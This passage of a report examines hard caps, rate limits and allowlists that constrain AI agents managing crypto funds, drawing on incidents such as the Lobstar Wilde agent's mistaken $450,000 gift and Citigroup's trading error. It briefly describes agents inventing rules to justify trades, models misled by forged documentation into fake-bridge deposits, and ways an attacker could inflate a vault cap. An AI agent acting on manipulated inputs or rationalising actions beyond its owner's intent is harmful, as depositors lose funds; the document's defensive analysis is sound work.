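*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's builder, pashpashpash, traces the error to a crash. The agent's session stopped working because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. The builder started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it relearned its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of a token named after it and giving the tokens to people who begged online, but not that its wallet already held about 5 per cent of all these tokens, a gift from their creator. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, mistook all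 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them. The builder values them at about $450,000, while Finder reports the agent's own estimate of about $250,000.

No attacker was involved, and the agent did not knowingly disobey its instruction. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked the gift. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), an article on a vendor's blog, notes that the crypto exchange Coinbase had launched wallets with caps per transaction and per session 11 days earlier. But the cap would have had to count every token in the wallet. The builder had deposited $50,000, and strangers had since raised the amount the agent could transfer to roughly ten times that.

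An alert is not a hard limit either, as Knight Capital's unread emails and disconnected $2 million limit showed.

Warnings that a user can dismiss failed at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, creating orders to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) with which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, the order system showed 711 warnings in one pop-up, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, which a trader may override, and the trader overrode all the soft blocks at once.

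One soft block applied to the total value of the orders and should have made the mistake obvious. But a data feed was down, so the message showed only that the total could not be found. Because of the same fault, the field the trader checked showed minus 58 million, which looked right. The trader then clicked OK on a final confirmation that showed about $196 billion.

The other warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large British banks, counts 65 of them in its *Final Notice* (2024). They applied to each stock separately and cancelled any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The rest went through because an average order in the basket was worth less than $1.3 billion. A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled everything.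 Citigroup's New York desk had such a block, set at $4 billion, but the London desk did not.

The next program in the chain refused seven more orders, leaving $189 billion, and later suspended many of the others. It also split each order into small pieces to sell over the day. The splitting was meant to follow the market's trading volume, but it accidentally limited the rate of selling too. The trader noticed and cancelled the orders 14 minutes after they went out. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1 per cent of what the program had received. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent, and the firm lost $48 million.

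Even a loose hard limit can stop a gross error. New York's $4 billion limit was 69 times the size of the trade that the London desk intended, yet it would have prevented the whole incident. The same limit would not have stopped a mistaken order for $3 billion.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a soft block is a tool that returns a warning and then carries out the action if the agent repeats the request. The agent would read all 711 lines but might make up a reason to ignore them, as the DX Terminal Pro agents made up rules to justify sales.

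### Kinds of limit

The table applies the main kinds of hard limit to the invented vault.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap | Amount in one market | $10 million | Errors in other markets |
| Relative cap | One market's share of the vault | 10 per cent | A share that grows because other money leaves |
| Cap on a shared exposure | Total in all markets with the same collateral, oracle or protocol | $12 million | Links between markets that the curator did not identify |
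| Per-transaction cap | Size of one transfer | $2 million | Repeated transfers |
| Rate limit | Amount moved in a given time | $1 million at once, then $50,000 a minute | Errors that nobody notices for a long time |
| Slippage bound | Gap between the expected and the actual price of a swap | 0.5 per cent | Loans, which involve no swap |
| Drawdown stop | Loss since a starting point | Stop the agent if the share price falls 2 per cent | Losses that the accounts don't yet show |

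Three of these limits would have let the entire $80 million through. The agent sent $2 million at a time, so every transfer would have passed the per-transaction cap. With a lower cap, it would have sent more transfers unless their number was also limited. A slippage bound would have detected no shortfall, because a lender who supplies $2 million receives a claim on $2 million, however bad the market is. The drawdown stop would have registered no loss, because a Morpho vault values a bad loan in full until someone liquidates it.

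Yurov's checklist asks for limits per market and per transaction. In this example, the limit per market does all the work.

### Caps in a Morpho vault

Morpho's second-version vaults enforce caps in the contract that holds the money. According to Morpho's *Liquidity Curation*, the curator attaches caps to identifiers. An identifier can stand for one market, or for everything that uses a certain collateral asset, oracle or lending protocol. Each has an absolute cap, in the vault's currency, and a relative cap, as a percentage of the vault's total assets. When the allocator tries to put money into a market, the vault checks the caps on every identifier that applies to that market and blocks the transfer if it would exceed any of them.

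With a 10 per cent cap on the eighth market, the invented agent could make five transfers of $2 million, and the vault would reject the sixth. The loss would stop at $10 million after five minutes and stay there even if people took a week to notice, provided new deposits did not raise the vault's total.

#### How exposure drifts past a cap

The vault checks its caps when money enters a market, including when a new deposit goes straight to the default market, but not when money leaves. In Morpho's example, a vault has 30 of its 100 units in one position, which has a 30 per cent cap. Depositors then withdraw 50 units, which the vault pays from its other holdings. The same 30 units are now 60 per cent of the vault, which the rules allow. Interest can also push a position over either kind of cap.

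A relative cap therefore protects depositors least during a run. Suppose the example vault has lost $10 million in the eighth market, but its accounts still value the loan in full. Half the depositors hear about the loss and withdraw $50 million. The accounts now show $50 million, but the vault is worth only $40 million, so the remaining depositors bear a 20 per cent loss despite the 10 per cent cap.

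An allocator can also deliberately raise the amount a relative cap allows. The vault compares each transfer with its total assets at the start of the transaction, which prevents anyone from inflating the total with a flash loan. But an allocator with $100 million could deposit it in the invented vault, raising its total to $200 million. In a later transaction, the 10 per cent cap would allow $20 million in the eighth market. After moving the $20 million, the allocator could withdraw the deposit, leaving the vault with 20 per cent of its money in that market. An AI agent may have no money of its own, but an attacker who could influence it might supply the deposit. An absolute cap of $10 million would prevent this, and a guide to the contract's code on Mintlify presents using both caps as the conservative choice.

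According to the same guide, the vault updates its record of how much is in a market only when the allocator moves money into or out of that market. Between moves, the record leaves out interest and losses, so it could mislead a supervisor who reads it as a live measure of exposure.

Caps can also block legitimate deposits. If a deposit would take the default market over its cap, the vault refuses the deposit instead of holding it idle. Suppose the default market has a 50 per cent cap and holds $40 million of a $100 million vault. A $15 million deposit would give the market $55 million out of $115 million, or 48 per cent. The vault refuses it anyway, because it compares the $55 million with the old total of $100 million, which gives 55 per cent. Someone then has to raise the cap, move money elsewhere or choose another default market.

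#### One cap for several markets

Caps on individual markets can still allow a large total loss when several markets accept the same collateral. If three of the hypothetical vault's markets, each capped at $10 million, accept the same collateral and it becomes worthless, the vault can lose $30 million. A single $12 million cap on total exposure to that collateral limits the loss to $12 million, however the agent divides the money.

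First-version Morpho vaults could not enforce a limit on total exposure to an oracle shared by several markets. Gauntlet's *Risk Parameterization & Controls* explains that the firm had to set a cap for each market and add up the exposure itself, outside the blockchain. In second-version vaults, the contract enforces the total limit. Gauntlet has a commercial interest because it sells curation in these vaults, but the difference is visible in the code.

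The shared cap keeps $18 million of the vault's money out of these markets. If the vault has nowhere else to lend that money, it gives up $720,000 a year at 4 per cent interest but avoids an $18 million loss if the collateral fails. The cap therefore saves money on average if the yearly chance of failure is above 4 per cent. If the vault can lend the money elsewhere at a similar rate, the cap costs almost nothing.

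Tight caps also leave the agent with less to do. Eight markets with caps of 10 per cent can hold only $80 million of the vault's $100 million. At 12.5 per cent the money just fits, but every market is full, so the agent can't move anything to get a better rate. For the agent to be useful, the caps have to add up to more than the vault's assets, but the agent can also misuse that extra room.

A curator can stop new lending to a market by setting its cap to zero, but the money already there stays until the allocator withdraws it. The Mintlify guide warns that a zero cap on a shared identifier stops new lending to every market that uses it, so each market also needs its own identifier.

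### Spark's rate limit

A cap limits how much money can be misdirected, and a rate limit controls how quickly that can happen. Spark, a DeFi lender, applies rate limits to the software that moves its funds among approved venues. The software runs outside the blockchain and sends instructions through an account called the relayer.

Each kind of transfer has its own allowance. As Spark defines it:

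available = min(*slope* × time elapsed + last amount, *maximum*)

The last amount is the allowance left after the previous transfer. The slope is how fast the allowance refills, and the maximum is the level at which refilling stops. Each transfer reduces the allowance, and the contract rejects any transfer that exceeds it.

From this one can work out the most that can move in a time *T*. The total moved is the allowance at the start, plus what refills, minus what is left at the end. The starting allowance is at most the maximum, the refill is at most *slope* × *T*, and what is left cannot be less than zero. So:

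total moved ≤ *maximum* + *slope* × *T*

An operator reaches this bound by spending a full allowance at once and then spending each refill as it arrives. Any refill due while the allowance is full is lost.

Suppose the hypothetical vault sets a maximum of $1 million and a slope of $50,000 a minute for transfers into the eighth market. In 40 minutes the agent can send at most $1 million + 40 × $50,000, or $3 million. The table compares this limit with the 10 per cent cap. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the weekend lasts 60 hours.

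| People stop the agent after | No limit | Cap only | Rate limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40 minutes | 80 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 hours | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A weekend | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The rate limit allows smaller losses than the cap for the first three hours, but it fails if nobody is watching, because a slope of $50,000 a minute comes to $72 million a day. For a vault without weekend staff, a lower slope matters more than a lower maximum. If the slope were $2 million a day, the pace of the human curator in the example, an unattended agent would lose about $1.06 million in the first 40 minutes and $6 million over the weekend.

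The rate limit also cuts the agent's loss from $80 million to $3 million, compared with the $2 million that curator loses in 40 minutes. The break-even ratio therefore falls from 40 to 1.5. If the curator makes two such errors a year, the agent can now make one every nine months and lose no more on average. People could be 95 per cent confident that the agent meets this standard after about 27 months without an error, compared with 60 years if it had no rate limit.

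But separate allowances add up just as separate caps do. If one fault affected all eight markets, each with its own allowance, the agent could misplace $24 million in 40 minutes. To limit losses from shared faults, a vault also needs a rate limit on the agent's total transfers.

#### Assuming the worst about the operator

Spark's developers assume that an attacker may fully control the relayer. The contracts must keep money from leaving the system, and the limits must keep losses reasonable until a separate account, the freezer, stops everything. This design suits an AI agent because nobody has to predict how the agent will go wrong.

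The assumption also explains why Spark combines rate limits with slippage bounds. A thief who controlled the relayer could not send the money to an outside address, but could waste it by swapping it back and forth between two tokens at bad prices. If each swap loses 0.5 per cent, 100 swaps lose about 39 per cent of the money. A slippage bound limits the loss on each swap but not the number of swaps. A rate limit on swaps, using the same settings as the invented vault, would cap their total value at $3 million in 40 minutes and the loss at $15,000. Spark tells whoever sets the limits to allow for such attacks.

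Spark reports that the system has run without fault since November 2024. Good limits could explain that record, but it could also be that nobody has yet managed to compromise the operator.

#### Rate limits on the way out

A rate limit that also covers withdrawals can trap the vault's money in a failing market. If the invented vault had $10 million there, it could withdraw $1 million at once and the rest at $50,000 a minute, so a full withdrawal would take three hours. In the Resolv collapse, USR lost almost all its value within 17 minutes. The vault could have withdrawn only $1.85 million in that time, even if the market had enough cash to repay everything.

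A curator can avoid this by limiting only deposits into markets. A mistaken withdrawal costs little more than lost interest, though the agent could return the money only at the limited rate.

Spark presents moving funds slowly in both directions as a benefit because it prevents a large lender from draining a venue in a crisis. Spark has reason to care about this because it runs its own lending market. A slow exit helps the other lenders in a market but leaves the vault's own depositors worse off.

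### How a limit caused wrongful liquidations on Aave

On 10 March 2026, a safety limit on Aave helped cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. The case involved wstETH, a token that represents staked ether, which is ether that its owner has locked up to help run the blockchain in return for rewards. As rewards accumulate, one wstETH slowly becomes worth more stETH, the basic form of the token.

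Aave caps the exchange rate between the two, so that nobody can inflate it and borrow against the false value. The cap starts from a reference rate on a reference date and adds an allowance for growth since then. In March the reference rate was 1.1572 and more than a year old. Chaos Labs' post-mortem explains what happened when its program tried to update it:

1. The program chose the actual rate of seven days earlier, 1.2282, as the new reference rate, and the date seven days earlier as the new reference date.
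2. The contract allowed the reference rate to rise by only 3 per cent every three days. The update needed 6.1 per cent, so the rate rose only to 1.1919.
3. No such limit applied to the date, which moved the whole way.
4. Aave added a week's growth to a reference rate that was far too low and arrived at a cap of 1.1939. The real rate was about 1.228.

Aave therefore valued wstETH about 2.85 per cent too low. This made loans with a thin safety margin look unsafe, and liquidators closed positions in 34 accounts, selling 10,938 wstETH. Chaos Labs puts their value at $26 million. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports Chaos Labs dashboard figures for the two affected markets that total about $27 million.

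The borrowers' loss was much smaller than that, because a liquidation also pays off debt. Liquidators gained about 499 ether, or roughly $1 million at that day's prices, mostly by buying the collateral too cheaply. Aave had no bad debt. It recovered 141.5 ether, and Chaos Labs proposed that Aave's treasury cover the rest.

LlamaRisk reports that this was the first update from a newly deployed "risk agent", but Chaos Labs describes the agent as an algorithm and mentions no language model. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the update took effect one block after the agent submitted it, with no human review.

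Chaos Labs first called the incident a configuration problem and denied that the design was at fault. It later accepted responsibility as the operator, but still described the incident as a rare case caused by the age of the reference rate. LlamaRisk replied that the 3 per cent limit was a known and fixed property of the contract, so the program should have allowed for it. LlamaRisk was also asking for the power to co-sign such updates, but its technical point is hard to dispute. A test run on a copy of the blockchain, or a simple comparison of the new cap with the current rate, would have revealed the error.

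The liquidations happened because the limit applied to only one of two numbers that had to change together. If the contract had rejected the whole update, the old cap would have stayed in place and no one would have been liquidated. Morpho's vaults reject in full any transfer that breaks a cap. Trimming a request to the permitted size is safe when any smaller amount is also acceptable, as with a deposit, but not when a partial change is worse than no change. An agent moving $10 million from one market to another could have the same problem if one limit trims the withdrawal and a different limit, or none, applies to the deposit.

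Chaos Labs planned to choose a date that matches the rate the limit permits, and to check that a new cap is above the current exchange rate. If an update needs too many small steps, people will make it instead. LlamaRisk wants a broader check before anyone approves such a program, in which an independent reviewer works out what would happen if the program submitted the most extreme update its limits allow. This would test the limits themselves, and the reviewer wouldn't need to see the program's code.

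### Money that takes another route

A hard limit restricts only the actions checked against it. OAK Research found that setting vault caps to zero did not stop the forced deposits in the Resolv collapse, because the caps restrict a vault's curator and allocator but not outsiders.

Citigroup had a similar gap. Its hard block cancelled any order for more than 95 per cent of a stock's average daily volume, but it covered orders that London traders sent directly to an exchange and not those sent through the algorithm that split them up. The FCA concluded that the same block on the algorithm's route would have cancelled every order in the basket.

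Both gaps were in the design and could have been found before the losses. To find them, someone would have had to list every way money could reach a market, instead of checking that each known limit worked.

### What trading regulators require

Securities regulators already require hard limits. The American market access rule dates from November 2010, 21 months before Knight's loss. It requires a broker to block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total, and orders whose price or size looks wrong. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explain that the size check must cover single orders or orders over a short period, which correspond to this report's per-transaction cap and rate limit. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) adds finer limits by sector or security where appropriate,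 similar to Morpho's caps on a shared exposure.

The rule applies equally to orders that a person types and orders that a program generates, and Citigroup's error shows why. The broker must control the limits itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule lets brokers choose their own limits, and many choose badly. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists the failings its examiners find. Some firms set limits too high for their business, or can't show why a limit is reasonable. Others run several separate systems without considering the total across them. Some raise a limit temporarily but have no procedure to ensure it is lowered again.

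Citigroup did the last of these in London. One of its controls suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. Within two weeks, Citigroup had returned the threshold to 5 per cent, cut its limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and added the missing limit on the total. The FCA and the PRA fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

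The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) suggests that trading firms now do this reasonably well. It looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all of them had adequate pre-trade checks. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. The main weakness was that some firms had not written down who was responsible for a control. The review added no new requirements.

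The market access rule covers only brokers with access to securities exchanges and similar venues, so it doesn't apply to a curator who lends crypto through a vault. Morpho's contract provides some of the missing protection, since an allocator can't put money into a market until the curator has given it a cap above zero. But the contract accepts any number as the cap. The Mintlify guide shows curators who prefer to rely on a percentage alone how to set an absolute cap so high that it has no effect.

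## Allowlists of permitted actions

A hard limit restricts how much an agent can do, while an allowlist refuses any action that isn't listed. Morpho's caps already work as a simple allowlist, since a market with a cap of zero is closed to the allocator.

A blocklist, by contrast, refuses the items on it and lets everything else through. This is weak protection on a blockchain, where anyone can create a new address in moments. A blocklist would let through a transfer to a thief's new address because nobody has reported the address yet, whereas an allowlist would refuse the transfer.

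Allowlists suit jobs that someone can describe in advance. Lobstar Wilde habitually gave tokens to strangers, so a list of permitted recipients would have stopped all of those gifts, while a $1,000 cap would have stopped only the disastrous one. A vault's allocator has a more predictable job, so its owner can list nearly everything it needs to do.

Something other than the language model has to enforce the allowlist, because the model may misread an instruction in its prompt, or an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, argues that defences inside the model will be inadequate as agents gain autonomy.

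### How precise a list can be

Suppose the invented vault's agent may only move money between the eight approved markets. Its owner can restrict it at five levels.

| Level | What the list fixes | Entry for the example vault |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Which contract the agent may call | The protocol that runs the eight markets |
| Function | What it may ask the contract to do | Deposit or withdraw, but not borrow |
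| Argument | The details of the request | One of the eight markets, in dollars |
| Recipient | Who receives the money, or the claim to it | The vault itself |
| Sequence | What must be true of a whole batch of calls | All the money ends up in the vault or the eight markets |

An allowlist that restricts only which contracts an agent can call protects very little. On many lending protocols, whoever makes a withdrawal also chooses the address that receives the money, so the agent could send the vault's deposits to a stranger through an approved contract.

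With two functions and eight markets, the full list has 16 entries, leaving aside some technical permissions that deposits need.

An owner may also give one agent several lists. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, approves a request if any of the agent's policies permits it, and otherwise sends the request to a person. Adding a stricter policy therefore restricts nothing while an older, looser one is still active.

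### How an Aera vault enforces its list

Gauntlet runs some of its vaults on a system called Aera. Gauntlet's *Guardian Model* describes two main roles. The owner decides which actions are possible, and a guardian, whose job resembles an allocator's, carries them out. A guardian can be a person, a fixed-rule bot or, in future, an AI agent.

Storing a long list on a blockchain is expensive, so Aera stores a fingerprint of it. The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same one. For a list of 16 entries, the process works like this:

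1. The owner's software hashes each entry, which gives 16 hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives eight. It repeats this to get four, then two, then one. The last hash is called the Merkle root.
3. The owner stores the root in the vault.
4. When the guardian wants to make a call, it submits the call with four other hashes, one from each round of pairing. These form the Merkle proof.
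5. The vault works out which entry the call would need, hashes that entry, and combines it with the four hashes in turn.
6. If the result equals the stored root, the call was on the list and the vault carries it out. Otherwise the vault rejects the call and, as Gauntlet explains, the whole batch it came in.

The proof stays short even for a long list. A million entries would need only 20 hashes.

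Suppose a forged message persuades an agent to send the vault's dollars to a new address. No entry on the list covers that call, so no set of hashes leads from it to the stored root. The agent's reasoning plays no part in this calculation. The agent can't extend the list either, because only the owner can replace the root, according to Gauntlet's *BaseVault*.

Entries can be very specific. *aera-contracts-v3*, Cantina's security review of Aera's code, includes test code with an entry that permits swaps on one exchange, through one function, from one named token to another, with the vault as the only recipient. The owner can also attach checks to an entry, such as a limit on how bad a swap's price may be. The guardian does not choose which checks run, and the same check can have different settings for different entries. After each batch, another check makes sure that no token approvals remain.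 An approval lets another contract take tokens from the vault, so a forgotten one could let money leave after the other checks had passed.

He and Chitra say that anyone can audit permissions of this kind, but this requires the owner to publish the list, because the entries can't be read from the root alone. Depositors can then check the list against the root. Otherwise, they learn about an entry only when the guardian uses it.

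In *Verifier*, the DeFi protocol Lido describes a combination of call-level lists and Merkle proofs, similar to Gauntlet's, for its own vaults.

He and Chitra write that hallucination must be "engineered out of the set of possible actions, not merely discouraged". Aera can exclude an invented address or function, but it cannot exclude an invented reason for taking a permitted action.

### Narrower and looser designs

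In DX Terminal Pro, the memecoin market, every agent had the same small set of permitted actions. Barton and colleagues write that the account acting for an agent could submit swaps through a single function, but could not withdraw funds, change the user's settings or strategies, transfer ownership or call other contracts. The user could still withdraw uninvested money, pause the agent or order an emergency sale.

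These restrictions made theft through the agent's account much harder, but they did little to prevent bad trades. Users could let an agent spend all its money in one trade and accept a price up to 50 per cent worse than expected.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) gives two sample configurations that show how the tightness of an allowlist depends on the agent's job. In the first, an agent pays for a streaming subscription. It may pay only one address, up to $10 at a time, at most once every 30 days, until its key expires. Even if an attacker took full control of the agent, the user would lose at most $10 a month.

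The second agent keeps a portfolio at 50 per cent ether, 25 per cent bitcoin and 25 per cent dollars. It trades when a holding drifts more than two percentage points from its target. It may use only listed protocols and trading routes, and may trade no more than 25 per cent of the portfolio a day. It could cause a much larger loss than the first agent, because nobody can know in advance which trades it will need. For the invented vault, that daily limit would be $25 million.

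| | Aera guardian | DX Terminal Pro agent | Algithami's portfolio agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Any call the owner has listed | Swaps among 12 tokens | Trades through listed protocols and routes |
| What enforces the list | The vault's contract | The contract limits the role, and separate software checks the tokens | Software that checks each trade before anyone signs it |
| Human approval of each action | Not required | Not required | The user confirms on a phone |
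| Who can stop the agent | The owner or any guardian | The user | The user |

Algithami classifies the portfolio agent as signing autonomously, but each transaction needs two of three key shares, and in the worked example the second share comes from the user's phone. Like Gauntlet's current practice, this design does not rely on the allowlist alone. The design is an illustration, and Algithami reports no results from running it.

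### Three requests to the example vault

The 16-entry list for the invented vault can be tried on three harmful requests.

The agent first tries to transfer $2 million to an unknown address. The list contains no transfer function, so the vault refuses.

It then tries to swap $2 million for another token at half the market price. The vault rejects this too, but only because the list contains no swaps at any price. If the owner had listed swaps on that exchange, the request would match the permitted venue, function, tokens and recipient, and only a separate price check could stop it.

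Finally, the agent tries to deposit $2 million in the eighth market, whose collateral has just become worthless. The contract, the function, the market and the recipient are all on the allowlist, so the deposit goes through. The agent can make 40 such deposits in 40 minutes and lose $80 million, the same amount it would lose without an allowlist.

An allowlist records an earlier judgement and does not change when the facts do. The owner approved the eighth market when its collateral was sound. The markets involved in the Resolv collapse had also been approved for the vaults that lost money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that in payments, a simple rule can check whether a counterparty is on a list, but somebody has to interpret the situation to decide whether it is "appropriate rather than merely allowed".

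FINRA, which regulates American brokers, has a similar concern. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". An allowlist can enforce the actual scope, which is what the owner wrote down. The deposit in the eighth market is within that scope but outside the intended one, since no owner wants to lend against worthless collateral.

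A human employee would usually understand this without being told. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says that agents, unlike employees, lack tacit knowledge. That may overstate the difference, because a language model that knew the collateral had collapsed in value might well refuse to lend against it. But the owner can't rely on the model to refuse, and the allowlist doesn't depend on it doing so.

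FINRA suggests that brokers consider how to restrict and track what agents do, and where to involve people. It sets no new rule and describes no case in which an agent exceeded its authority. Among its member firms, the most common use of generative AI is still summarising documents and extracting information from them.

### What a list stopped in testing

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) tested an allowlist against 140 scripted attacks on a crypto wallet. The list covered contracts, functions, recipients and the parties allowed to receive token approvals. It stopped 100 of the attacks and cut the attackers' total gains from $12.18 million to $558,000.

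The list stopped all 90 attacks in which the request was harmful from the start, for example because it paid the attacker or used a fake exchange. It stopped only ten of the other 50, in which something changed after the check but before the transaction was executed. In some of those 50 attacks, a token's owner raised its transfer fee. In others, a trader moved the price just before the agent's swap.

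The ten that the list did stop involved an exchange pool whose owner could replace its code. The list blocked the pool because the pool was not on it. Ghosh points out that a listed pool with replaceable code would have been just as dangerous, because each entry identifies a contract only by its address, and the code at that address can change.

The list also refused 20 of 120 honest transactions, all of them swaps it did not recognise.

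These percentages are weak evidence about real attacks, because Ghosh designed the tests and most of the attacks used unknown contracts, which are the easiest case for an allowlist. The split between the two groups is more informative because it follows from how an allowlist works.

Ghosh also tested a language model as the guard. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the transactions in 60 of the attacks and stopped 35, while the allowlist stopped 50. The model caught some price manipulation that the allowlist missed, because it detected that the agent had set no minimum price. But it approved every deposit into a fake version of a bridge, a service that moves money to another blockchain. In a smaller trial, two Claude models operated the wallet. Both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge that they had found in false documentation, and the allowlist blocked it.

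Ghosh's remedy is to check the result of a transaction as well as the request. The wallet calculates in advance what it should hold afterward, and cancels the transaction if it ends up with less. None of the 50 attacks that relied on a change made money against this system. But the check needs correct prices. The invented vault's deposit in the eighth market would probably pass it too, because the vault would send out $2 million and receive a claim that the oracle values at $2 million.

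### Faults in the checks themselves

A well-written allowlist fails if the code that enforces it checks the wrong thing. GroveLabs uses a system adapted from Spark's, which limits software to approved venues and bounds the price of its swaps. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Grove ALM Controller Smart Contracts* (2025) rated one fault in the code as high severity. The price check on one exchange did not compare what a swap returned with what it should have returned at a fair price, so it gave no real protection. GroveLabs found the fault independently at the start of the review and corrected it by using an average of recent market prices.

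Two medium-severity faults concerned permissions more directly. One let the software name an approved pool for the limit check while the money went to a different pool. The other appeared when the owner narrowed the range of prices at which the software could invest. The new range applied to new positions, but the software could still add money to an old position outside it. GroveLabs fixed both.

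Cantina found similar problems in Aera. The most serious one let a guardian use permitted swaps to bypass the daily loss limit. In another, the vault tracked token approvals made through the usual function but not those made through a second function that some tokens provide. The developers fixed these too.

The auditors found these faults by looking for ways around each check. Before giving an agent access, an owner can do some of this by submitting forbidden calls on a copy of the blockchain and confirming that each one fails. That tests the restrictions the owner has thought of, but an audit is more likely to find the ones the owner missed.

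### Narrow lists and wide lists

A narrow list can prevent an agent from limiting losses in a crisis. Suppose the invented vault has $10 million in the eighth market and can't withdraw it because borrowers have taken all the cash. A buyer who expects some recovery offers 60 cents on the dollar for the vault's claim. The agent could recover $6 million by selling, but the list permits only deposits and withdrawals.

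If the owner adds an entry for such sales, the agent can also sell a sound claim at 60 cents after a false alarm and lose $4 million. The entry saves more than it loses only if the agent causes fewer than three false alarms for every two real failures, assuming the other sums stay the same. A minimum price could make the entry safer, but one high enough to prevent cheap sales of sound claims would also prevent the sale of a failed one.

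GroveLabs faced this choice when it corrected its price checks. It strengthened the checks on deposits into pools but left those on withdrawals weaker, because it thought it was more likely to need a quick exit than to face a malicious operator. ChainSecurity notes that this conflicts with GroveLabs' stated aim of preventing the operator from extracting value. A fast exit from a pool can also lose money at a manipulated price, whereas a withdrawal from a lending market returns the amount owed if the market has enough cash. The invented vault can therefore safely give its agent more freedom to withdraw than GroveLabs could.

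In an emergency, any Aera guardian can pause a vault within one block, but the pause stops every guardian operation, including withdrawals, until the owner lifts it. In the invented vault, it would be better to remove the allowlist entry for deposits into the eighth market and keep the entry for withdrawals. In Aera, only the owner can do this, by setting a new root. On Morpho, lowering the market's cap to zero immediately blocks new deposits and still allows withdrawals.

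A wide list, by contrast, lets the agent combine entries in ways nobody has considered. The invented vault's 16 entries allow 4,096 sequences of three calls. If the owner also permits swaps among three tokens on two exchanges, that adds 12 entries and raises the number of sequences to nearly 22,000, more than any reviewer can examine. Checking the vault's holdings at the end of each batch is more practical, but like Ghosh's check, it depends on correct prices.

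Before adding an entry, the reviewer therefore has to consider what it allows in combination with the existing entries, whether anyone can change the contract behind it, and which price source its checks use. This review takes time, and many vaults also impose a delay before a new market takes effect, so the vault may miss good opportunities while it waits. The burden is modest for a vault with only a few markets, but a strategy that depends on being early in new markets may not be worth running under a strict allowlist.

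### Widening the list as an agent earns it

Gauntlet proposes starting with a narrow list, such as one kind of rebalance on one vault, and extending it as the agent proves itself. He and Chitra want curators to ask "what exact action set has this agent earned?" instead of whether they trust it. Algithami similarly recommends beginning with agents that can only read data or simulate transactions. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

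It is hard to decide what counts as proof. Gauntlet's agent Aria has reviewed more than 200 proposed code changes, and Gauntlet has adopted 61 code changes after human approval. These figures, like the count of alerts Aria has triaged, show that it is useful but not how often it is wrong. The number of Aria's proposals that people rejected would help, but it would be weak evidence of whether Aria could move money safely, which is a different task.

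Gauntlet would get a better record by letting the agent propose transfers while people continue to make them. It could then compare each proposal with what the market did next, and identify the times when the agent should have acted but proposed nothing.

Most decisions in such a record would come from ordinary days. If an agent made no mistakes in 450 decisions, one could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 0.7 per cent. But if only five of those decisions involved a real market failure, one could be equally confident only that its error rate on such failures was below about 45 per cent.

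In the earlier comparison, an agent without limits did better than a slow curator only if it misread fewer than one failure in nine. To be 95 per cent confident of an error rate that low, the curator would need to see the agent judge 26 real failures correctly in a row. At two failures a year, that would take 13 years. Developers replace models far more often, and a new model may make different mistakes, so the old record would not fully carry over.

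Hard limits make the standard easier to meet. If a rate limit holds the agent's additional loss to $3 million instead of $80 million, the agent can misread up to three failures in four and still lose less on average than a curator who leaves $10 million in the failed market. Three correct judgements in a row, which might take 18 months, would then be enough to meet the standard. An owner who wants to widen an agent's list could therefore start each new permission with a low rate limit and raise it as the agent's record grows.

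Replaying past failures could provide evidence sooner, but a model trained on accounts of the Resolv collapse may reproduce the right answer from memory. Elm Wealth's test with old front pages may have had the same problem.

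## Fixed rules for when data fail or markets break

An allowlist entry stays valid even after the facts behind it have changed. A fallback rule allows for such changes by putting a fixed instruction in the agent's place when something specified happens. It has three parts:

- The trigger is the condition that starts the rule.
- The action is what the system then does.
- The handback is the condition on which the agent gets control again.

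South Korea's stock exchange has a rule with all three parts, described in Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). If the main share index is down more than 8 per cent for over a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes, then resumes after a ten-minute single-price auction. The exchange halted trading under this rule on 28 and 29 July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports another halt on 15 October.

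A hard limit blocks one action but leaves the agent free to try another, and a veto works only if someone is watching. A fallback rule works without anyone watching and restricts the agent until control is handed back. It also responds the same way to the same readings, so a curator can test it in advance. Language models are less predictable, and some that traded memecoins changed their choice in most reruns of the same situation.

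### The Simplex architecture

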